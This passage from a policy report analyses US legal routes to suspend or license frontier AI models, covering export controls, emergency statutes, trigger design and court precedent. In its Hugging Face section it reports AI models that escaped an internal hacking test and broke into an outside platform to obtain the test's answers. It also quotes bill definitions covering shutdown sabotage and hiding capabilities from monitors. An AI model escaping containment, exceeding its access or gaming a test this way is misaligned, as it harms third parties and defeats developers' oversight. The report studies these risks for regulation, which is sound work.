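Rozenshtein thinks the law would depend on what Hegseth demanded. If he wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, both sides had a respectable argument. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, that would look much more like a new product, and by default the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. A credible threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour, even without a win in court.

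Authority for compulsory testing before release is even harder to find in the act. In May 2026 the press reported that the White House was considering a review system for new models. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) concluded that forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit neatly into any part of the act. The Institute for Law & AI had been more confident two years earlier, when it called the main legal objections to Biden's order dubious. Much of this difference arises because they were assessing different requirements. Biden's order required companies to send reports, and they could release a model as soon as they had done so. A court could accept that duty and still reject a duty to wait for approval.

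The president can also approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. The memorandum suggests that developers could use this to adopt common safety standards, or even to agree on a pause or on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. This would remove one legal obstacle for companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did, and it would not require an act of Congress.

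### A renewal that lasts until 11 December

Congress renewed the Defense Production Act after September 2026, but only for about ten weeks. The act has always had a sunset clause, though a few provisions do not expire. It lapsed after 30 September 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone said at the time that agencies could not issue new contracts with priority over other customers until Congress revived it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the annual defence bill passed that December moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026.

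The president signed the next extension in early September as part of a stopgap funding act, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's text for that part of the funding act, moves the expiry date to 11 December. As of 6 December, most of the extended act was due to expire in five days unless Congress voted again.

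Hardly anyone in Congress wants the Defense Production Act to end. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* reports that a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a longer renewal. Even so, Congress has kept the act in force through short extensions. A standby licensing power would have far more opponents, so if it had a sunset clause, it would be more likely than this act to lapse by accident.

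### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main US system of export controls. It lists more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export to at least some countries. Under these rules, a company in San Francisco that shows controlled software to a French engineer in the same office is also exporting it. This is called a "deemed export" and may need a licence too.

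The bureau can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first proposing a rule or inviting comments. The letter states that a particular action needs a licence because it might serve a prohibited use or user. In August 2022 the bureau sent one to the chip company Nvidia about sales to China and Russia, and the requirement took effect immediately. The law firm HSF Kramer considers the 2026 action against Anthropic consistent with the bureau's growing use of these letters.

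The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that the government would soon find new uses for export controls in overseeing AI. Ball and Frazier left export controls off their shortlist of possible legal bases in May 2026, and the administration used them five weeks later. The omission is understandable, since Ball and Frazier were looking for a power to make companies submit models for testing, which export controls do not provide. Export controls let the department ban something and then set conditions for lifting the ban.

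The export regulations generally exempt published software, so the bureau can do little about further copies once a developer has put a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download. A rule against publishing weights would raise a free speech problem, because in the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. According to the memorandum, weights might be easier to restrict than ordinary code because no human can read them, but no court has settled the point. Export controls are therefore strongest against hosted models, which the company can switch off anyway, and weakest against open weights.

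Hosted models raise a different question because the weights never leave the data centre. A customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back. Anthropic could have argued that it had exported only answers, most of them harmless.

The bureau's catch-all rules cover exports that might help someone build missiles, certain drones or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and exports for some military uses. They do not obviously cover criminal hacking, such as using a model to break into a bank's systems. An order based on the risk of hacking would therefore need to cite possible use by foreign armies or intelligence services, or rest on some other provision.

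### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the law behind most US sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency, the Act lets the government investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could use the Act to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, or to set safety conditions for foreign companies that offer models in the United States.

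The finding may be easier to make than it sounds, because a president worried about a model's hacking abilities could try to use an existing emergency declaration. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015. President Biden relied on that declaration in 2023 when he ordered rules that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models.

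But the threat has to come at least in substantial part from outside the country, which makes the act harder to apply to a model built in California. The act also exempts "information" and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a court would count model weights as either. Ball and Frazier thought courts would probably reject any attempt to base a review system for American companies on this act. The Supreme Court had already ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, which makes a broad reading even less likely.

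### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A few dozen technology companies and security firms got access, as did the US government. According to Ball and Frazier, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours.

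On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release, for a security review of up to 30 days. The order stated that nothing in that part of it created "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Anthropic then showed the government Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and released it to the public. Within days the Commerce Department cited reports that users could get around the safeguards, and on 12 June it ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer says it was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

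Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed a limited set of vetted users to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July.

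OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, and declined to publish it. The White House has given its "SI Force" until 31 December to hire auditors. If it meets that deadline, the auditors will start more than six months after the government first took a model off the market.

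### How fast the power worked

Officials needed almost no lead time to use the statute. The order came only a few days after Fable 5's public release, so the decision and paperwork cannot have taken longer than that. Access ended the day the order arrived. Like Nixon's price freeze, the order was a simple ban that officials could impose without setting up an organisation in advance.

Some of that speed came from Anthropic, which chose to negotiate instead of suing. Its chief executive had just published an open letter asking for more regulation to block unsafe releases. A developer that refused could have sought a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein notes courts can sometimes grant within days. The government's order also had to reach only one well-known company, which ran the model on servers it controlled.

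The order also affected Americans, although it did not forbid them from using Fable 5. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect customers' citizenship and nationality. If Commerce sends the same letter next year, a developer with working nationality checks could keep serving its American customers. Blocking only non-Americans might satisfy a department worried about foreign spies, but it would not address the risk that a model escapes its developer's control or that a criminal in the United States misuses it.

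The June order therefore supports the claim that the government can already stop a dangerous model less strongly than it first appears to. It shows that the government can use an old statute to stop a model within hours when the company cooperates and cannot sort its users, but developers can refuse to cooperate or build a way to sort their users.

### Criteria, hearings and appeals

The Commerce Department published no criteria for the June order, before or after issuing it. Anthropic had no hearing before the deadline, and 90 minutes was hardly enough time to prepare for one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions that normally let a company ask a court to review an agency's decision. Anthropic could still have claimed that the order violated the Constitution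 or went beyond the statute.

It never tested those claims. HSF Kramer concludes that other companies may get a faster and better result by cooperating than by suing. Anthropic got its models back after 18 days, whereas the importers who sued over Trump's tariffs waited about ten months to win. A developer with a strong case therefore has good reason not to sue, and the legal weaknesses of export controls on AI remain untested. This gives the department more power in practice than a court might allow.

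Legion, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued over the order in June because its teams in Canada had lost access to Anthropic's models. The government lifted the controls about a week after the suit became public, which may have left the court with little to decide. Anthropic's dispute with the government over the Defense Department's decision to call it a "supply chain risk" was also in court that summer. That case concerns military contracts and would not settle whether Commerce can order a model offline.

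OpenAI had even less to appeal against, because it had agreed to a government request and there was no order for a judge to review.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration cited national security, specifically the risk that people would use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic agreed to security commitments before the department dropped the requirement.

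There is a fair case for acting as the government did. The model was already public, so if its safeguards really had failed, attackers could have used it during the few weeks that notice and comment would have taken. Bullock criticises how the government acted, but says that whether the decision was wise depends on whose account of the vulnerability one believes.

Lutnick's explanation is harder to defend than the order itself. "Alignment" with US interests could mean that Anthropic had fixed the flaw in its safeguards or that it had agreed to something unrelated to safety, so another developer reading the statement would not know what to fix in its own model. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration's record gives little reason to assume the first meaning, and it wants Congress to hold hearings on both the Anthropic order and the GPT-5.6 launch.

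Businesses abroad also object that they could lose access to American models without notice, for reasons they may never learn. A hospital in Madrid that builds its records system on an American model now has to plan for that. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their contracts and contingency plans. Some companies will presumably switch to models that the US government cannot cut off, including Chinese ones with open weights. The government would then have less influence over which models people use.

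### Why critics call it de facto licensing

By July 2026 the leading American developers had reason to believe they needed official permission to release a model, regardless of the executive order's wording. They had seen Anthropic lose its best models for 18 days and OpenAI hold back a launch until officials approved it. The Center for American Progress reports that experts across the political spectrum describe the result as de facto licensing.

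Anthropic's two models actually needed a licence from 12 to 30 June, which is why Lutnick's letter could say that they no longer did. But the requirement applied to a single company, came after Fable 5 was on sale, and legally concerned only foreigners. OpenAI's launch looked more like ordinary licensing because officials reviewed the model before most customers could use it, but no law required OpenAI to wait.

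| | Anthropic's models, June | GPT-5.6, June and July | Licensing under a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped the release | Export licence requirement | Government request | Ban on unapproved models |
| Timing | After Fable 5's release | Before the broad launch | Before release or training |
| Who had to comply | One named company | Nobody, formally | Every developer the law defines |
| Published criteria | None | None | In the statute or regulations |
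| Time to a decision | 18 days | 12 days | Congress can set a limit |
| Way to challenge it | Lawsuit on narrow grounds | No order to challenge | Hearing and appeal, if Congress provides them |

The times in the table are short compared with the three months that Nixon's Price Commission needed to make its first decision, but they measure only how long the companies waited. An approval is sound if the authority tested the right things and would have refused a model that failed. Officials may have done excellent work on both models in those weeks, but nobody outside the government and the two companies can check without the criteria or the test results.

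The arrangement also depends on a credible threat. Ball and Frazier argued in May that companies would accept a short voluntary review because it was the best way to avoid a compulsory one. The June order made that argument much more persuasive. But a small developer with no foreign customers has little to fear from export controls, and a developer that plans to publish its weights could do so before officials know the model exists. A licensing statute would bind both, provided its definition covered their models.

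The review is also fragile because Trump created it by executive order, and he or a successor can end it the same way, without a vote and perhaps without an announcement, since the framework is secret. The evaluators might then move to other jobs, and a later government that wanted licensing would have neither their experience nor a statute. If Congress had required the agency to keep a record of each review, later officials could at least read how their predecessors had decided.

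## Can the trigger be defined in advance?

The Commerce Department never published the level of danger that led it to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. A standby law has to set that level in advance, when its drafters can only guess what the danger will look like. They can choose among five kinds of trigger: a test result, an incident, a count of deaths or damage, an official's finding, or a further vote of the legislature.

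### Five kinds of trigger

A capability trigger brings the law into force once a model passes a stated test, such as breaking into a simulated company network without human help. This trigger can take effect before anyone is hurt. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense than one based on computing power.

Test results are noisy. Suppose the law applies to any model that completes at least half of 20 hacking tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent should fall below that threshold, yet it has about a 41 percent chance of completing ten or more tasks in one run. If an agency could run the test three times and apply the law if any run reached ten, that chance would rise to about 79 percent. A model with a true rate of 55 percent should be covered, but it has a 25 percent chance of falling short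 on a single run. With 200 tasks, the two single-run error rates fall to roughly 9 and 7 percent. The number of tasks and attempts therefore matters as much as the threshold, and a statute that specifies only the threshold in effect lets whoever runs the test decide which models the law covers.

An incident trigger activates the legislation only after a specified event, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. It is harder to manipulate than a test and needs no forecast. But it comes too late for the first victims, and officials may not hear of the incident unless the developer reports it.

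A count of deaths or damage is the hardest trigger to abuse, because officials can't easily invent 50 casualties, but it is also the slowest. The NotPetya malware spread around the world in June 2017. The shipping company Maersk took until August to estimate its own losses at $200 million to $300 million, and the US government did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. A law triggered by $1 billion in proven losses would have come into force well after the harm was done.

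If the trigger is an official's finding, it may come at any time or not at all. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a pollutant from new cars once its administrator judges that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare. Campaigners asked the agency to regulate greenhouse gases in 1999. The agency refused in 2003, the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in 2007, and it made the finding in December 2009. In 2025 a later administration proposed to withdraw the finding.

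Requiring a legislative vote to activate the law gives the best protection against a rogue official, but standby law was supposed to make that vote unnecessary. The president would also have to sign the measure, so the result is an ordinary statute whose text was drafted in advance.

### Acting too early and acting too late

A trigger that is hard to misuse usually demands strong evidence, which tends to arrive late. A simple calculation shows how much this can cost. Let F be the loss from suspending a harmless model and M the loss from failing to stop a dangerous one. Suspending the model is worthwhile when the chance p that it is dangerous satisfies

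p > F / (F + M)

Suppose F is $2 billion and M is $100 billion (both figures are invented). The government should then act once the chance that a model is dangerous passes about 2 percent. If the law makes the government wait until danger is more likely than not, the government won't act on a model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, accepting an expected loss of $30 billion to avoid one of $1.4 billion.

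But hardly anyone could show that a frontier model is less than 2 percent likely to be dangerous. An official applying that standard could suspend almost any model, including one from a company the president dislikes. The formula leaves out this risk of abuse because it assumes the official is honestly trying to estimate p.

Drafters can ease the conflict by limiting how long the first order lasts and how much it costs the developer. If it lasts a week and costs $100 million, a mistake does limited damage and an official who abuses the power gains little, so the law can accept weaker evidence. A restriction lasting months should require stronger evidence. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this pattern with its provisional and final orders.

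### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Tom's Hardware. Both had escaped from an internal hacking test and were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to a news report posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

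The incident is a good test of the current wordings because it was serious but not catastrophic. Nobody is known to have died, and no public estimate of the damage is close to $1 billion.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model gives help with certain weapons that is not publicly available, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

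The Hugging Face break-in matches two of these, the cyberattack and the evasion of control. The numerical thresholds are harder to meet, but they apply to potential harm, so the Commerce Secretary would not have to wait for the harm to occur. The Secretary could argue that a model that broke into Hugging Face for test answers might also break into a hospital network. The act also covers development and internal use, and its emergency power has no exception for testing. The Secretary could therefore issue an order, though OpenAI could reply that stealing test answers is far from causing 50 casualties.

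The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it first appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might well prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", so the drafters should say which meaning they intend.

Under this definition, the harm from each incident is counted separately. If a model caused 2,000 unrelated intrusions costing $1 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

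OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the break-in, because the bill's reporting duty covers any loss of control. The duty to report deception by a model has a narrow exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". A test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception, so if a model deceived its developer during one, the developer would still have to report it.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

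Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
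- it causes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

These limits are lower than the FRONTIER Act's, and three of the four can be met without any deaths or damage. But the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", which appears to rule out the break-in.

The government could argue that the break-in began in a test and continued outside it, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the models had left theirs. The phrase "other structured testing" weakens this argument, because the bill doesn't define it or require such testing to take place in a controlled environment.

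Even without the exception, the loss-of-control wording fits this case poorly. OpenAI wanted its models to do well on the test, and they were trying to. Their goal was arguably the intended one, even though their methods were not. It helps that the bill lists altering safety restrictions without permission as an example of losing control, but the example falls under a definition about goals.

The bill's $500 million revenue test has another problem. It counts earnings from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, which could mean either the particular model or all of a company's large models together. The second reading makes more sense, and it covers OpenAI. Under the first, a newly released model would escape the law until it had a full year of sales, and an unreleased one would escape altogether.

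#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer causes. Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reports that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's controls. The break-in involved both a cyberattack and an escaped model, but the Commerce Department would still have to convince a federal judge that a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage remained.

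The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports Nathan Calvin's objection that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. If the break-in was over and the next one was hypothetical, that omission could decide the outcome.

Anthropic had used looser language in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The break-in would fit that phrase more easily than it fits the October draft.

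#### The SAFE AI Act and California

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", in the words of Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The phrase doesn't specify a number of casualties or list possible causes. A Commerce Secretary could have applied it to OpenAI's models on the day of the disclosure, or could have decided that the danger had passed because the company had regained control.

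California's recommendations of 18 November use a similarly open word. The state could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), which draws on the governor's release. The release mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so officials presumably had cases like this one in mind.

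The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That power depends on what a developer is doing, so officials could use it before any incident. It would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the California and SAFE AI phrases are standards of judgment with no stated evidence behind them. That is true of the summaries, but California's full report appears to go further. In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), Bullock praises the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

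Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers an event or situation that "threatens serious damage" to human welfare in the United Kingdom or part of it, and it counts disrupted communications as one kind of damage. Like the FRONTIER Act, it covers damage that has not yet happened, but it sets no numerical thresholds.

| Text | What brings the emergency power into force | Must an incident have happened? | Hugging Face break-in |
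|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | Possibly, if the Secretary can show that much worse was foreseeable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident outside testing | Yes | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's draft | Same figures, fewer causes, and a judge's agreement | No | Doubtful |
| SAFE AI Act (sponsors' description) | "Serious and immediate danger" | No | Depends on the Secretary |
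| California's recommendations | "An emergency" | Not stated in the governor's summary | Depends on the state |
| Britain's 2004 act | Threat of serious damage | No | Unlikely without a threat to Britain |

The open phrases would let an official act on this incident, and they would let another official act on much less.

Timing is a further problem, and better wording of the trigger would not solve it. Hugging Face reported the break-in five days before OpenAI gave its own account. An order under the FRONTIER Act has to name the developer and the model, so officials might not have known which developer to name until OpenAI came forward.

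### Contingent laws in the Supreme Court

American courts have long accepted statutes that take effect when an official finds that something has happened. *Field v. Clark* (1892) concerned a tariff law that admitted sugar, coffee, hides and a few other goods duty-free. The president had to suspend this exemption for any country whose own duties on American goods he considered unequal and unreasonable. Importers, including the Chicago retailer Marshall Field, argued that Congress had given away its power to legislate. The Supreme Court disagreed and called the president "the mere agent of the law-making department", because Congress had already fixed the duties that would follow from his finding.

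In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) the president had more to decide. The law let him raise or lower a tariff by up to half to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs. He had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The court upheld the law because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is still the test for whether Congress has delegated too much.

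Courts have rarely struck down a statute for delegating too much legislative power. The Supreme Court did so in *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935), where the statute let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas but didn't say when he should impose the ban or what he had to find first. A dormant licensing power with no activation test would be open to the same challenge.

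A standby licensing law with no defined trigger might still survive a court challenge. The 1970 act behind Nixon's price freeze required no finding before the president imposed controls, and a meatpackers' union challenged it after the freeze held back a wage rise. In *Amalgamated Meat Cutters v. Connally* (1971), a three-judge court found enough guidance in the act's purpose and history, and noted that the power was due to expire within months. It also expected officials to develop standards as the controls went on, so that courts could check later decisions against them. But this was a lower court judging a short-lived economic measure, and Congress should not assume that courts would be as lenient with a permanent AI regulator.

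In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld by six votes to three a programme in which the Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise phone and internet service. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. The majority required only that Congress set a clear general policy and clear limits on the agency's authority, and that it give more guidance when it grants more sweeping powers. By that reasoning, a licensing law does not need a numerical trigger such as 50 deaths to be constitutional.

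Even judges who want stricter limits on delegation accept contingent laws. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented in 2025, wrote in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) that Congress may make a rule apply only if the executive finds certain facts. On this view, a statute that sets out the whole licensing duty and leaves CAISI to determine whether a model can copy itself would be legally safer than one that lets a Secretary decide when licensing seems wise.

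The tariff and telephone cases were about whether Congress *may* delegate a power, while the major questions doctrine is about whether it *did*. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency rely on a seldom-used provision to move electricity generation away from coal. A dormant licensing power will also have gone unused by the time anyone needs it. Congress can address this by plainly stating the power to forbid training or release, and adding that disuse does not narrow it. The trigger needs to be equally plain. If the statute covers models that copy themselves, an official who invokes it over a model's hacking skills is likely to lose in court.

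### Free speech and due process

Mark and Scher sort the likely lawsuits against AI restrictions into three groups, based on free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to provide due process, and the Fifth Amendment places a similar requirement on the federal government. They conclude that effective regulation can survive these challenges if legislators prepare for them.

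Whether a trigger would survive a free-speech challenge depends a lot on whether it concerns a model's actions or the content of its output. Courts are more lenient with rules that serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression. A trigger based on breaking into computers has a good chance of qualifying. One based on spreading dangerous ideas would face much tougher scrutiny, and so might one based on explaining how to make a pathogen, although the government's interest there is very strong.

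If judges treat releasing a model as speech, vague criteria become a serious weakness. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a local law on newspaper racks partly because the mayor could refuse a permit for almost any reason. A licensing law whose only test was whether a model was a "serious danger" could be challenged on the same ground. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the court also required censors to decide within a short fixed time and made them responsible for going to court. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the developer has to sue instead.

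Due process normally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes something away, but emergencies are an old exception. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards if the inspectors were wrong. That reasoning supports an immediate order against a dangerous model, provided the developer gets a real hearing soon after. It gives little support for leaving a license application undecided for months.

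Developers must also be able to tell when a duty has begun. When penalties run to millions of dollars a day, a court is unlikely to punish a company for missing a trigger that nobody announced. Suppose CAISI makes its finding when a developer is four months into a six-month training run. The law has to specify whether the developer must stop at once, may finish but not release the model, or may carry on. If it doesn't, the first use of the licensing power will probably lead to a lawsuit over that question.

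### The state abortion laws of 2022

Thirteen US states passed laws to ban most abortions if the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision protecting a right to abortion. South Dakota passed the oldest in 2005, and the court overruled *Roe* on 24 June 2022. These laws are an unusually large test of automatic triggers because one event set off thirteen statutes with different wording.

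| What the law waited for | States | When the ban was due to start |
|---|---|---|
| The ruling itself | Kentucky, Louisiana, South Dakota | 24 June |
| An official's certification, made the same day | Arkansas, Missouri, Oklahoma, Utah | 24 June |
| Certification and a waiting period | Mississippi, Wyoming, North Dakota | 7, 27 and 28 July |
| Thirty days after the court's formal judgment | Idaho, Tennessee, Texas | 25 August |

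Seven of the thirteen bans took effect on the first day, some of them more than ten years after the legislature had voted. Requiring an official to certify the ruling caused almost no delay in the four states where that official was ready and willing to do so.

The last three states waited two months because their laws counted from the Supreme Court's "judgment," which the Court formally issued 32 days after its opinion. North Dakota's attorney general started the countdown after the opinion without waiting for the judgment, and a judge ruled that he had acted too early.

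State judges suspended five of the thirteen bans that summer, in Louisiana, Utah, Kentucky, North Dakota and Wyoming. A federal judge also blocked the part of Idaho's ban that covered emergency care. Appeal courts had restored the Louisiana and Kentucky bans by early August, while the other three remained blocked into 2023. Most of the lawsuits challenged the bans under state constitutions, as they could have challenged any ordinary statute. But in Louisiana, the legislature had passed several overlapping laws, and the challengers argued that nobody could tell which one was in force.

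A law that has never been used can also need amending as soon as it takes effect. Tennessee's abortion law had no outright exception for saving the patient's life, only a defence that doctors would have to prove after being charged. Legislators changed this in 2023.

These laws show that an automatic trigger can work within hours, but they had two advantages that an AI law would lack. Their trigger was a Supreme Court ruling, which is public, has a date, and comes from a body whose authority nobody involved disputes. They also imposed bans, which need no new agency. No court will announce that an AI model has become dangerous, so an AI statute has to create an equivalent trigger, such as a signed finding that CAISI must publish.

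### What a drafter has to specify

The wordings above fail in fairly ordinary ways, and most of the repairs are short. A drafter would need to settle at least these points:

- **Who decides.** The statute should name the official who makes the finding and a deputy who can act if the post is empty.
- **Whether acting is optional.** The FRONTIER Act says the Secretary "may" issue an order. The 1890 tariff law in *Field v. Clark* made it the president's duty to act once he was satisfied. A duty needs a deadline for making the finding, or the official can avoid it by never deciding.
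- **What counts as evidence.** For a capability trigger, this includes the version of the test and the number of attempts. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for one, which gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any.
- **Where testing ends.** An exception for tests should stop applying once a model affects anyone else's computers.
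- **Whether harms add up.** The text should say if many small incidents with the same cause count as one.
- **Whom it covers on the first day.** This means deciding about models already on sale, unreleased models and training runs under way.
- **What starts and ends it.** A published document with a date avoids North Dakota's problem. The FRONTIER Act is good on the ending, since each order must state the conditions for lifting it.

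Congress could also use several triggers in sequence. A model's escape from a test could automatically suspend that model for seven days. The Commerce Secretary could extend the suspension after finding a continuing danger. If the Secretary also found that other developers' models could escape, the licensing duty could begin for all of them. OpenAI's models would have met the first condition when they reached the internet, before they accessed Hugging Face's systems, but the seven days could not have started until OpenAI noticed the escape.

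## How much delay remains when the law is ready

After a trigger puts a licensing law into force, the authority still needs regulations, money, staff and tests before it can judge a model. A finished statute could therefore take effect within days, but the authority's first sound decision could still be more than a year away. Congress can shorten some of that wait through the dates it writes into the statute, but recruiting evaluators and building tests take time whatever the statute requires.

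### Start dates in the current bills

The bills that include emergency orders let officials use them at once or nearly so. Most other measures start later:

| Text | On enactment | Within 90 days | Within 180 days | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Emergency orders; public reports on new models | – | Three sets of regulations; a channel for incident reports | Risk plans, audits and registration at one year; outside verifiers later still |
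| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders | Updated definitions; rule requiring a means of shutdown | Voluntary shutdown standards | Yearly updates |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | – | – | Regulations naming the models covered; guidelines | – |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | – | Compulsory testing programme | – | Plan for a permanent regime |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Emergency orders, almost at once | – | – | Most other measures at 18 months |

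The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Moran, would give developers seven days to report events such as a model evading oversight or showing dangerous hacking skills. But it covers only models that the Commerce Secretary has designated by regulation, so nobody would have to report until that regulation existed. The FRONTIER Act defines its models in the statute, so some of its duties could start on the first day. Its 72-hour rule for reporting incidents would still have to wait, because developers must report through a channel that the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up.

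The verification duty in the FRONTIER Act has no fixed start date. Under the US House of Representatives text, the largest developers must hire a verifier within a year after the first one with room for a client is licensed, so the duty would never begin if no suitable verifier applied. If the regulations are ready at month six and the first such verifier is licensed at month nine, developers have until month 21 to hire one. Verifiers must report at least every six months, so the first regular report could arrive as late as month 27, and the audit cannot stop a release. The Under Secretary could order an earlier assessment in some cases, such as after a serious incident.

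The duty to publish a risk plan, by contrast, starts after one year even if the regulations are late. That protects the public from a slow agency, but developers might have to write their plans before they know the minimum requirements.

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the AI Risk Evaluation Act would require the Energy Department to test for loss of control and "scheming behavior", among other things, within 90 days. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control. The department could meet its deadline with existing tests, which might be good enough for collecting evidence but not for refusing a licence.

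From the first day, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to shut down a model, but the U.S. House of Representatives text allows 90 days for the rule requiring companies to keep the means to do it. The voluntary standards on how to shut a model down could come 90 days after that.

The MONITOR Act would need the most preparation because the bill leaves the evaluations until after enactment, and its regulator could not soundly approve any model before setting them up.

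State protections could also disappear during the wait. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not delay its override of state rules on audits and disclosure, so those rules would apparently lose force on enactment, a year before the federal audits were due. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of the same gap in June, when OpenAI proposed its own federal framework. Trahan's November revision reduces the problem by leaving stronger state laws in place. Under a standby statute, the gap could last for years because the federal duties might never start. Its drafters should leave state laws in force until the federal authority is working.

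### Three timelines

Suppose drafting a licensing bill takes six months, passing it takes another six, and putting it into practice takes 18. The first two figures are assumptions. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks between the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act, but Bullock writes that months of intense negotiation came before that draft. The 18 months match the wait in the SAFE AI Act draft.

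In one possible breakdown of the 18 months, the agency waits three months for its money, spends six recruiting evaluators and another six building tests with them, then takes three to decide the first application. Meanwhile, other officials spend 12 months on the regulations and finish them before the tests are ready.

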